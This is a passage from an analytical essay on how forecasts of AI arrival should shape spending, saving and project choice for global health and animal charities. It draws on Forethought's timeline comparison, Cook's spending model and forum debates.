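| Curve | Chance of disruption after January 2037 | Clinics' lead if they avert 50 in the last period | Clinics' lead if they avert 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 24% | +6.35 | −0.85 |
| BROAD | 53% | +20.9 | +5.0 |
| LATE | 83% | +33.0 | +8.1 |

If the figure is 50, people who accept different curves can agree on the clinics without settling their disagreement about AI, but if it is 20, the choice depends on which curve they accept.

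News about the next two years can still matter if it makes late disruption less likely. Suppose the charity responds to Lifland and colleagues' November forecast by raising the chance of disruption before 2029 and reducing the chances of the other three scenarios in proportion. The clinics remain the best choice until the chance of disruption before 2029 reaches 56%, when the chance of late disruption has fallen from 24% to 15%. The forecast's range is 35 to 65%, so a figure from the upper part of that range would change the choice.

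The animal charity's choice between equipment and research depends even more on distant dates. Under EARLY, the disruption has an 81% chance of coming before 2040, in which case the research helps 100,000 fewer animals than the equipment. This subtracts 81,000 animals from the research's expected lead. A 12% chance of disruption between 2040 and 2060 adds about 28,000, and a 7% chance of disruption after 2060 adds 63,000. The research leads by only 10,000 animals, and more than two thirds of its gains come from disruption after 2060.

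If two percentage points of that 7% were moved to before 2040, the research would help 90,000 animals in expectation and the equipment would be the better choice. Nobody can forecast 2060 that precisely, and the 7% comes from an assumption about the shape of EARLY's tail. The charity would do better to investigate how much of the research's benefit would survive the disruption.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

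People who work on AI must similarly choose which scenario to prepare for. They often discuss this choice in terms of leverage, the impact a given effort would have if a scenario occurred, regardless of how likely it is. A common view is that early scenarios offer the most leverage because few people are working on them and the danger is greater.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill (January 2026), questions that view. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help.

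- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. The world looks much as it does now, and AI then improves very quickly.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. AI at today's level or above has had most of a decade to spread through the economy.
- **End of 2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. People who work on AI safety have had almost twenty more years to learn and build up resources, and AI probably improves more slowly once it takes over the research.

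Mia Taylor and MacAskill distinguish between work that prevents AI from seizing power and work that improves the future if AI does not seize power, for example by making a coup harder. Let p be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and v the value of the future without one. If a takeover makes the future worth nothing, the expected value of the future is p × v. Work that raises p by Δp adds Δp × v, and work that raises v by Δv adds p × Δv. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more when the future without one would be good, and improving the future is worth more when a takeover is unlikely.

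Each of them compared v across the three dates by estimating four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on the conditions in the rows above it being met.

| | Mia Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
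| No other lasting catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and strike good bargains with those who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Reported value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

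Mia Taylor's estimates are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because he is much less hopeful about people's values. But comparing dates depends only on the ratios between estimates, and on those they roughly agree. They estimate that the future is worth about 30 to 50% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55 to 90% more than if it arrives in 2045. The 90% may be too high, because Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the reported 0.14, which would put her estimate at about 75%.

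The middle date does best because an early date carries more risk of a coup in the United States and a late date carries more risk from a Chinese lead. Mia Taylor thinks that if AGI arrives in 2027, the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, and a tiny group would take control in about half of those cases. Together these give a 24% chance of extreme concentration of power. For 2045 the chance is about 27%, but nearly all of it comes from China, whose chance of a decisive lead rises to 50%.

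Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 30 to 50% more in that scenario, for example by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1. Mia Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. They doubt that funders could, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time, and suggest that funders aim for scenarios closer to 2035. They tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future after AI focus on scenarios more than ten years away, mainly because a takeover is less likely in them.

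They also warn that the ranking could easily change. They expected v to be highest for the latest dates until they thought harder about China. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the principle that both the value of the future and the reduction in risk matter.

### Does any of this apply to health and animals?

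The Forethought note is about AI work, so a malaria charity should not increase its estimates by 30 to 50% for the 2035 scenario. Those percentages measure how likely civilisation is to reach something close to the best possible future, and a child saved by a bed net can have a good life in a future that falls far short of that. Some of the reasons behind the percentages may still apply to malaria work.

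One is that resources grow. AI safety organisations can build money and staff for a single critical period, and the note puts past growth in the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years of growth would roughly double the community's resources at 10% and increase them almost sixfold at 25%. Malaria has no such critical period, because it kills people every year. A late disruption helps a health charity mainly by giving it more years to work. Growth matters more to a project that builds the animal movement, since a larger movement could run more campaigns in those extra years.

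But past growth may be a poor guide. According to a footnote in the forum copy of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the money committed to effective altruism rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. Of that $46 billion, $16.5 billion came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

Neglectedness applies less well, because the number of people who pay for bed nets does not depend directly on when AGI arrives. Among animal charities, there could be an indirect effect if many donors abandon slow projects because they expect AGI soon. Some very good projects would then lose funding, and the next donor to support one might achieve more than usual.

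More time also brings better knowledge. That helps trial sites, which would have more vaccines to test. But a research team that discovers something in 2030 may achieve less than it expects, because somebody else would probably have found it by 2040.

A slower transition is the reason that applies best. Mia Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to change the world more gradually if it arrives late. Better software can speed up AI research almost at once, but chip factories take years to build, so an AI boom that depends on factories will probably be later and slower. For a clinic or a farm, this suggests a short lag after an early arrival and a longer one after a late arrival. In the example with nets and clinics, the clinics would then avert more deaths in the last two periods and perhaps fewer in the first two, so the late scenarios would influence the choice even more.

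### Do early scenarios offer more leverage?

Ord posted *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with much of it but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. These estimates are close to EARLY.

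Greenblatt argued that early scenarios offer more leverage for several reasons besides neglectedness. Work is easier to design for a world that has changed less. Early scenarios are also riskier, and he thinks most work on AI achieves more in a riskier world. People also think more practically about problems that are close. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord accepted that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. But he did not think these advantages justified working only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

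Health and animal charities, too, can plan better for a familiar world. Next year's bed-net campaign will be much like the last one, while nobody knows what a clinic will need in 2045. But a careful estimate of each project's benefit already includes this advantage, so a planner who also gives short timelines extra weight because of it counts it twice.

The argument about risk does not apply to most non-AI work. Someone trying to prevent an AI takeover can achieve more when a takeover is more likely, but a net saves no more lives if AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2045. Early disruption makes the clinics less effective without making the nets more effective. As long as the clinics do no harm, the nets can therefore avert at most 10 more deaths than the clinics, while the clinics' advantage in a late scenario has no such limit. Late scenarios therefore offer more leverage than early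 ones for most health and animal projects.

There are exceptions where AI itself determines when the work matters, such as controls on the ingredients for biological weapons and campaigns against farm subsidies that AI might enforce permanently.

Greenblatt also argued that work designed for short timelines is usually still useful if AI takes longer, whereas work designed for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. This is largely true for work on health and animals. For example, the deaths that bed nets prevent in 2027 still count if AI arrives in 2050, but a clinic that is only half-built when AI arrives in 2028 may not prevent any.

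But a project can remain useful in a late scenario and still be the worse choice there. The nets avert 10 deaths in that scenario and the clinics avert 50. To change the decision under EARLY, the nets would need to avert about 26 more deaths indirectly after 2037, more than twice as many as they avert directly. They might avert some this way, because a campaign trains staff and produces lists of households that later campaigns can use.

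AI safety research may come closer to meeting that standard. A researcher who studies today's models for two years also gains skills and trains colleagues, and they can all turn to other problems if AGI takes longer. Mia Taylor and MacAskill accept this but point out that some work for long timelines cannot be postponed without loss. The same is true of rural clinics and research on wild animals.

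Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of AI work should aim to improve the future after AI and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He did not accept either part at the time, but he was very uncertain.

### Acting as if AI will arrive late

Even if most of the decision value comes from late scenarios, assuming that AI will arrive after 2037 can lead a planner to the wrong choice. The assumption works only if the options are equally good in every other scenario. Card players who can win only if a particular card comes up can play as if it will, because their choice makes no difference otherwise. The planner's choice does make a difference, because the nets avert more deaths than the clinics if AI comes early. When the clinics avert 20 deaths in the last period, a planner who assumes late disruption will choose them, although the nets avert 0.85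 more deaths in expectation.

Different decisions also depend on different scenarios. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagines a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs to prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. A mayor who assumed a single date would neglect one of these preparations.

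Some events that would delay AGI, such as a great war or an economic collapse, can also damage the non-AI project. If AGI is delayed only because the research is hard, or because governments agree to slow it down, hospitals and parliaments can carry on much as before.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great war before 2037. If the war happens, the chance that AI disruption comes after January 2037 is 60%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. The total chance of late disruption is the same 24% as under EARLY (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), but the war has happened in 25% of the scenarios where disruption comes late, compared with 10% of all scenarios.

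If the clinics avert no deaths after a war, the last period is worth 6.6 instead of 9.6, and their total lead falls from 6.35 to 3.35. The correlation can reverse a closer decision. If the clinics avert 30 deaths in a peaceful late world, they lead by about 0.8 when the planner applies the overall 10% chance of war to the last period. They lose by 0.25 when the planner uses the correct 25%. (Both figures ignore the smaller effect of war on the earlier periods.)

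The Forethought note puts the chance of lasting catastrophe much lower, at 1.5 to 3% for the 2027 scenario and 4.5 to 5% for 2045. But these figures cover only disasters that end civilisation or do it lasting damage. A regional war or a long depression could ruin a health programme without doing either, so a planner should use a higher figure.

A collapse in the value of AI companies could also damage slow projects, even if most of the economy survived. According to the Forethought note, investments in today's leading AI companies should do best if AGI comes soon, since a longer wait leaves more time for a slump or for rivals to overtake them. If a charity's main donor holds shares in those companies, the donor may be able to give least in the late scenarios where the clinics would avert the most deaths. The charity should then lower its estimate of the clinics' benefit in those scenarios.

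Planners can also raise their estimate of the chance of late arrival only because it matters more to their choice. In the example with nets and clinics, the last period accounts for 62% of the decision value if we add the four figures without their minus signs, but it has only a 24% chance of happening. A planner who treated the 62% as a probability would count the size of the payoff twice. In the version where the clinics avert 20 deaths in the last period, this mistake would put the clinics ahead by 4.7 deaths, when they are actually behind by 0.85.

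The same confusion can make early dates seem likelier than they are. Ord thinks some of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same forecast. People who worry about a catastrophe talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, while more cautious people talk about later dates because those are likelier. A health charity that borrows a date from AI safety researchers should therefore ask whether the researchers expect AGI by then or are preparing in case it comes that early.

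## Should funders spend sooner, save, or split their bets?

The charities in the earlier examples had a fixed sum and had to choose between projects. A foundation with an endowment also has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest and give away later. An early AI transition could make its savings worthless, but it could also multiply them or reveal much better ways to use them.

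### Cook's model of fast and slow spending

In 2022 Tristan Cook built a model of this choice for funders of global health and animal welfare. The funder starts with some money, M, which earns real interest at a rate r. Each year the funder spends x on fast projects and y on slow ones, so the money changes at this rate:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

Cook's fast projects, such as pain relief, help only in the year when the funder pays for them. His slow projects, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, help in the first year and then continue to help for many more. The model treats all past slow projects as a stock, B, which grows as the funder pays for more of them and wears out at a rate λ:

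dB/dt = c × y^α − λB

The constant c measures how much slow projects achieve. The exponent α is below 1, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, because a funder pays for the best projects first. Fast projects have a constant of their own, a. (Cook allows them a different exponent too, but his examples use equal ones.) The funder tries to make this total as large as possible:

U = ∫ [(a × x)^α + B] × S(t) × exp(−kt) dt

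S(t) is the chance that AGI has not arrived by year t, and k is a discount for other catastrophes and the chance that good opportunities disappear. Nothing counts after AGI arrives, which amounts to a persistence factor of zero.

Cook then adds a probability p that the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends all the remaining money on fast projects. For each possible arrival date, this adds p × M^α to the total, weighted by the chance of that date and discounted at k.

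He published two examples. In both, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but a quarter as much in the long run. Both also assume that the money grows at 5% a year, k is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a one-year warning. One example has a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061. The other has a 50% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the funder spends more on fast projects in that case.

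A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a slow project does 1 unit of good in its first year and a fast one does 5. The slow project's benefit fades by 5% a year, so it does 20 units in the long run. The 3% discount reduces those 20 units to 12.7, and the chance of AGI reduces them further. The last column below assumes that each kind of project's benefit rises with the square root of its funding, and it ignores saving.

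| Timeline | Value of the slow project (the fast one is worth 5) | Share of spending that goes to fast projects |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 12.7 | 13% |
| Median of 2040 | 8.8 | 24% |
| Median of 2030 | 6.5 | 38% |

Even if the median arrival date for AGI is only eight years away, the best slow project is worth more than the best fast one, unless the hazard exceeds about 13% a year. About a third of the fast spending in the bottom row would happen even if AGI were not coming, because the funder has already paid for the best slow projects. Cook said the same about part of the fast spending in his own example.

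Cook endorsed his conclusions only weakly and said he built the model to illustrate the problem, not for making decisions. Its results are sensitive to the inputs. The model assumes that opportunities to do good never change, uses a discount for other risks that Cook called slapdash, and fits the whole timeline into a limited number of years, which distorts the probabilities.

A larger model, built for funders of AI safety, gives a rough estimate of how much a warning might help. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, found that these funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital each year, should spend between 5 and 35%. A six-month warning, during which funders spend a tenth of their money, made the outcome 36% better than no warning. A one-year warning, during which they spend a fifth, made it 56% better. Cook later accepted the economist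 Philip Trammell's criticism that the model treated the warning period in a subtly wrong way. He had not recalculated the results, so the 36% and 56% figures may be wrong.

Other models also favour faster spending when timelines are short, but by different amounts. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the favoured rate is never more than 5% a year. An earlier version of that model favoured much faster spending because it gave no value to money left over after AGI.

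### When is it worth saving for another year?

The value of leftover money matters just as much to a health or animal charity. Suppose a foundation can spend a dollar now or invest it for a year at 5%. Let h be the chance of disruption during that year, and let m be the good that the saved dollar does if the disruption comes, compared with the good it would do today. Saving is better if:

(1 − h) × 1.05 + h × m > 1

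If money is useless after the disruption (m is zero), saving is worthwhile only when h is below about 4.8%. The next table uses the average hazard from January 2029 to January 2031.

| Curve | Chance of disruption each year | Lowest value of m at which saving pays |
|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 17% | 0.75 |
| BROAD | 6% | 0.18 |
| LATE | 2% | 0 |

People who expect AI to arrive late can therefore save for ordinary reasons. The best-known argument for saving is patient philanthropy, which Trammell explains in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. If a donor invests $1,000 at 5% a year, it will grow to more than $125,000 after a century, and the trustees will probably know more by then about how to use it.

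The chance of disruption weakens this argument but does not always defeat it. A dollar invested now would grow to about $5 by 2060. If a disruption would make that money useless, its expected value is 35 cents under EARLY, $1.15 under BROAD and $2.30 under LATE. Waiting until 2060 is slightly better under BROAD because the hazard falls after 2038. The forum post *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* treats AI timelines as the main reason to reject more saving. If AGI were unlikely to arrive this century, its argument would almost certainly favour spending less now.

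### Would money still be useful after AI arrives?

For someone who accepts EARLY, the case for saving depends on whether m is above 0.75. In the February 2025 thread *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a biologist working on lung disease gave a reason to think m is close to zero. The biologist argued for giving generously to global health now because they would not be alive to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence went badly, and nobody would need the help very much if it went well.

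Caleb Maresca, an economist, replied that there were other possibilities. AI might do nearly all the work people are now paid for, leaving billions of people with no income or savings while the owners of capital grew richer. A donor who had saved could then help a great many people. Animals might also need help, even if AI turned out well for humans.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a similar future in which each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so everyone has a reason to save beforehand. A charity's endowment might gain in the same way.

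William MacAskill and Tom Davidson make a stronger case for saving in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about early-stage research. They think a donor who invests well before AI begins to improve itself rapidly could plausibly multiply the money 10 to 100 times, then spend most of it during the rapid improvement. By that time, AI might do work that charities now struggle to hire people for, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions could find bargains.

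But growth is only one part of m. Suppose the investment grows tenfold, the donor has a 30% chance of still controlling it, and each dollar does a quarter as much good as it would today. Then m is 10 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is just enough to justify saving under EARLY. If the chance of keeping control were only 10%, the donor should spend now.

Funders who save could lose control of their money in several ways. A government could seize the profits of AI companies, a crash could wipe out their shares before AGI arrives, or an AI could take power and ignore human property rights. The trustees might also change their minds about what the money is for. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that a donor could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, but that would not prevent expropriation.

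Cook told the biologist that capital would probably not be useful. He thinks the most likely result of AGI is that humans lose power or die out, and he is unsure how much individual wealth would matter even in the better outcomes. Jackson Wagner, another participant, agreed that money would eventually lose its use, but expected a transition period first, when ordinary people could still influence what happens. Wagner thought Maresca's scenario was too specific to save for.

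The best time to give also depends on how much other donors are giving. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, gives the example of a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits for it to grow to $10 billion, the fortunes of other donors who own AI shares will also have grown tenfold, and the $10 billion might then be 1% of the $1 trillion donated each year. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas Carol N argues for 30 to 50%.

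A donor's share of total funding is a poor measure of impact for bed nets, since a net protects a child equally well whoever else is giving. But new donors would use up the cheapest opportunities. If they pushed the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to $15,000, a foundation's savings would have to triple to save as many people as before. New giving could be large enough to raise costs that much. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the think tank Center for Global Development, estimates that the AI boom could produce $50 billion to $100 billion of philanthropic spending a year over the next few years.

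Saving also leaves present needs unmet. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor giving $10 billion in cash to poor people, who could invest it themselves at 7% a year. If they would rather spend it on food and school fees, the donor seems to have little reason to make them wait. This is a good objection to saving money that would otherwise go to cash transfers. It is weaker for bed nets and cage-free campaigns, because infants and hens cannot choose when to receive help.

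MacAskill's argument for waiting also depends partly on his aims. Carol N suggests that he worries less than others about extinction because he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. Carol N also suggests that a donor might see better how to influence those futures once the rapid changes begin. A malaria charity has no such reason to wait, so it would have to show that a dollar spent later will prevent more deaths than a dollar spent now.

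### Do low interest rates mean that AI will come late?

Financial markets might offer independent evidence of when AGI will arrive. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023; "EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis) argues that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. In either case they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more.

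The effect should be large. In a standard model with a relative risk aversion of 2, a common assumption, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about two points to the interest rate. If investors expected growth to rise from 2% to 10% a year, rates would go up by about 16 points. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds roughly one point.

Yet real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

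Later evidence is harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released AI models. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect general AI sooner. In the simple model, this would mean that good news about AI progress led investors to expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

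Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors still expect more growth. AI might shift wealth towards rich households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download, so the two reactions partly cancel out in an average over all releases.

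The theory is uncertain too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. People may save less if they expect AI to make familiar goods cheap, but as much as possible if they expect it to let them buy extra decades of life. In Maresca's model, by contrast, the race for wealth raises the one-year interest rate to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

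Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence for a late arrival, but they do show what a foundation can earn by waiting. A foundation that accepts EARLY and keeps its money in government bonds earns a few percent a year while facing a 17% annual risk that the money becomes useless. Anyone who expects AI soon and still wants to save needs an investment that would do well if AI arrived soon and that they believe the market has underpriced.

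### Splitting a budget

A funder who cares only about expected benefit has no reason to split a budget just to reduce risk. If one project does more good per dollar in expectation however much the funder spends on it, that project should get everything. Splitting can make sense when good projects do less good per dollar as their funding grows, when the funder may learn something, or when the funder is averse to risk.

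Suppose a foundation has $100 million for global health over the next five years. It puts $10 million into a reserve, $5 million into keeping a small research field alive and $5 million into staff who can move between projects. That leaves $80 million for fast and slow projects.

The benefit from fast projects is 10 times the square root of the amount spent, in millions of dollars, so $1 million buys 10 units of good and $4 million buys 20. Without disruption, slow projects would do three times as much good for the same money, but all of that good would come 10 to 30 years from now. As calculated earlier, a benefit with that timing keeps 14% of its value under EARLY, 36% under BROAD and 67% under LATE.

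| How the foundation spends the $80 million | EARLY | BROAD | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on fast projects | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Half on each | 90 | 132 | 190 |
| All on slow projects | 38 | 97 | 180 |
| Best split for that curve | 97 | 132 | 201 |

The even split is never more than about 7% worse than the best split, so the foundation can use it without deciding which curve is right. Even under EARLY, it does as well as spending everything on fast projects, because the first few million dollars spent on slow projects go to unusually good ones.

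This result depends on how quickly the good projects run out. If the benefit is proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the even split loses 19% under EARLY and 14% under LATE. A small foundation that would barely use up the good projects of either kind should put more of its money towards the scenario it thinks most likely.

The foundation could also give part of the $80 million to projects that are useful whether AI arrives early or late. Wagner suggested looking for work between proven health programmes and AI safety, such as reforming clinical trials or getting new treatments to poor countries sooner. Both would help patients now and would matter more if AI produced a rush of new medicines. A commenter on Carol N's post gave the example of growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions. Such work takes a long time, and the commenter expects the risks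 of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as AGI approaches, so starting then would be too late.

The $5 million for the research field is a form of insurance. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to keep the field's key laboratories and data going for five years, and rebuilding the field after a closure would cost $15 million. Keeping it going is cheaper on average if the chance that the foundation will want the field after five years is more than one in three. The chance that 2032 begins without disruption is about 43% under EARLY and 75% under BROAD, so the insurance is worth buying under either curve if the foundation would almost certainly want the field in an undisturbed world. It would not be worth buying for a field that another funder could restart in a few months.

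Flexible staff are useful for a similar reason. A team that knows how to plan deliveries, negotiate with health ministries and check results could distribute nets in 2027 and a new vaccine in 2031, while a team trained to run only one programme may have nothing to do if that programme ends.

### A reserve and its triggers

Under EARLY, the $10 million reserve would earn too little to justify waiting. It is worth holding only for its option value, the benefit of postponing a choice until the foundation knows more.

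Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the $10 million would do 100 units of good in fast projects either way. In slow projects, it would do 180 units if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. If the foundation has to choose today, fast projects are better, because slow ones would do only 90 units on average. If it will learn in two years whether AI will arrive early or late, it can wait and then pick the better option, which would do 140 units on average. Even if waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth, the average is still 126.

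A real warning would be less reliable. If it comes in only half of the cases where AI arrives early, the chance used in Cook's examples, the average falls from 140 to 115, or about 104 after accounting for delay. If there is also a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where AI arrives late, the latter figure falls to 96, and the foundation should have spent the money on fast projects at the start.

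The November 2026 METR report shows how unclear a warning can be, since forecasters still disagreed afterwards about whether a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A foundation with no agreed rule might spend the whole year arguing about whether this was the moment to act. It could agree on triggers like these beforehand:

- If the average of several named forecasts gives more than a 25% chance of disruption within two years, the foundation stops making grants that pay off after 2035 and signs provisional contracts for fast projects.
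- If that average exceeds 50%, it spends the reserve within twelve months.
- If neither has happened by January 2030, it gives the reserve to the best project available.

The percentages are only examples, and a foundation should choose its own by repeating the calculation above. Without the final date, the trustees could keep saving indefinitely, because each new year seems likely to bring better information.

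Spending a lot of money quickly is also inefficient. Under the square-root rule, spending $10 million a year for ten years achieves more than three times as much as spending $100 million in one year. Cook later called dumping money at the last minute "a bit silly" and thought it more sensible to spend at a higher rate throughout. His original post recommended that funders consider building the capacity to spend quickly before they need it. For a malaria funder, this could mean agreements with net manufacturers and a list of districts that could receive extra nets at short notice.

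Some projects would make sense only after a reliable warning that AGI was near. A commenter on Cook's post suggested that if a good outcome from AI were a year away, cheap bed nets that wear out after twelve months might be a better buy than durable ones. HIV treatment that costs too much to fund for a lifetime might be worth funding for one year. If the warning were false, these purchases would be a mistake, because the nets would wear out and the patients would still need their drugs.

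The foundation also has to decide where to invest the reserve. Shares in AI companies would probably do best if AI arrives early, so they suit a reserve for fast spending but not money set aside for a clinic in 2040. Zvi opposes investing in AI to give more later, partly because he thinks it could bring the danger sooner.

### Conrad's advice to grantmakers

In August 2026, Conrad gave at least a 50% chance that AGI or transformative AI would arrive within one to six years, and argued that grantmakers outside AI were preparing for only one of its consequences, an increase in donations. Anthropic was expected to go public, and many of its shareholders planned to donate some of the proceeds. Even if most of this money went to AI safety, Conrad thought the rest could double funding for animal welfare or global health.

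Some grantmakers were therefore spending more in 2026, so that their spending would rise less abruptly when the new money came. Others were helping to start projects that could later absorb very large grants. Conrad thought they might have as little as nine months to get many of these projects started. A commenter asked for forecasts of how much money would arrive and when, which matters because a charity that hires staff in anticipation of funding has to lay them off if the money doesn't come.

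He also suggests that grantmakers make more grants that would still be worthwhile if AI arrives early, and ask which obstacles would remain if science suddenly became much faster. He thinks almost every field contains neglected projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as a typical grant if AI came soon.

Such a project would need a much smaller advantage than that. Conrad writes of a 25 to 60% chance of transformative AI within five years. A project that is useful only if that happens has to do 1.7 to 4 times as much good as a typical grant to break even. But he gives no estimate for any particular project, and funders who look for the largest payoff are especially likely to find one that has been overestimated. A grantmaker could start with small grants to test whether the project works at all.

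Conrad also recommends reading about AI regularly, getting to know people who work on it, and using AI tools to do perhaps ten times as much background research on each grant. He compares a possible turning point in AI policy to March 2020, when Covid suddenly changed everyone's plans. People already following AI would have less catching up to do. This advice takes little effort and is useful on any timeline, but the extra research will improve a grant only if the grantmaker lacked published facts rather than reliable evidence from the field.

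### Why not move to AI work instead?

A funder who takes the early arrival of AGI seriously enough to rearrange a health budget might reasonably ask whether to fund health at all. Wagner raised this objection to Cook's model in 2022. He thought it "almost" a parody for a funder convinced that AGI was close to rush money into quick welfare projects instead of trying to influence the coming changes. Cook answered that he thought health and animal causes were worthwhile in their own right, and that AGI made only some of their projects less attractive.

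It is easy to confuse AI undercutting a project, which means reducing the good the project does, with AI work outweighing it, which means doing more good with the same money or effort. Suppose an animal grant would do 100 units of good in a world without AI, but 60 once the funder allows for disruption from AI. AI has undercut the grant by 40%. An AI safety grant of the same size that does 300 units of good outweighs the animal grant, and would do so even if AI had not undercut it.

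The survival curves, the persistence factors and Rethink Priorities' article cover only how far AI undercuts a project. One reader of that article warned that people in other causes might settle for small changes to their current work and never ask whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

The most common reply to the suggestion that grantmakers move to AI is comparative advantage. Conrad does not expect many health or animal grantmakers to move, mainly because they know their own fields and an AI funder would do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI nonprofit. That is a good reason for many individuals to stay, but for a grantmaker who would be a third as effective in AI, it would still be right to move if AI work is more than three times as important. Another reader pointed out that a grantmaker could also take a different job in AI, and might be doing harm by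 drawing donors away from AI safety. Conrad wondered whether his advice was still a form of denial.

The reply is also a better argument for people staying in their jobs than for donors continuing to fund the same cause. An experienced malaria specialist would take years to become an expert on AI, but a donor can give to an AI safety fund tomorrow and let its staff choose the grants. Many foundations, however, can decide only how to spend their money within a particular cause, because their founders or donors have restricted it.

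Some people stay in non-AI causes because their values differ. A donor may feel a special duty to people who are poor today, or may care mostly about animals and doubt that safer AI would help them. But concern for people alive today is not enough to rule out AI work, since an AI catastrophe would kill them too. If a grant reduced the chance of everyone's death by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $5,000 per life, would cost $40 million. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore choose the AI grant if it has that effect and costs less than $40 million.

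Trials have shown that nets prevent deaths, but nobody can measure an effect of one in a million. A donor who distrusts such estimates, or who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone, has a reason to stay with nets. So does someone who thinks current AI safety work achieves little or even speeds up dangerous research. Wagner noted that even people almost certain that AI will kill everyone could reasonably give to global health if they thought nothing would prevent that.

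By 2025 he had also softened his objection, saying he had been thinking of the largest donors, not individuals, and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable. The distinction is reasonable, because a foundation with billions of dollars can pay experts to compare causes and can fund several at once. The lung biologist had neither the technical skills for AI safety nor firm views about AI policy, and would have had to rely on other people's judgement to give well in that field.
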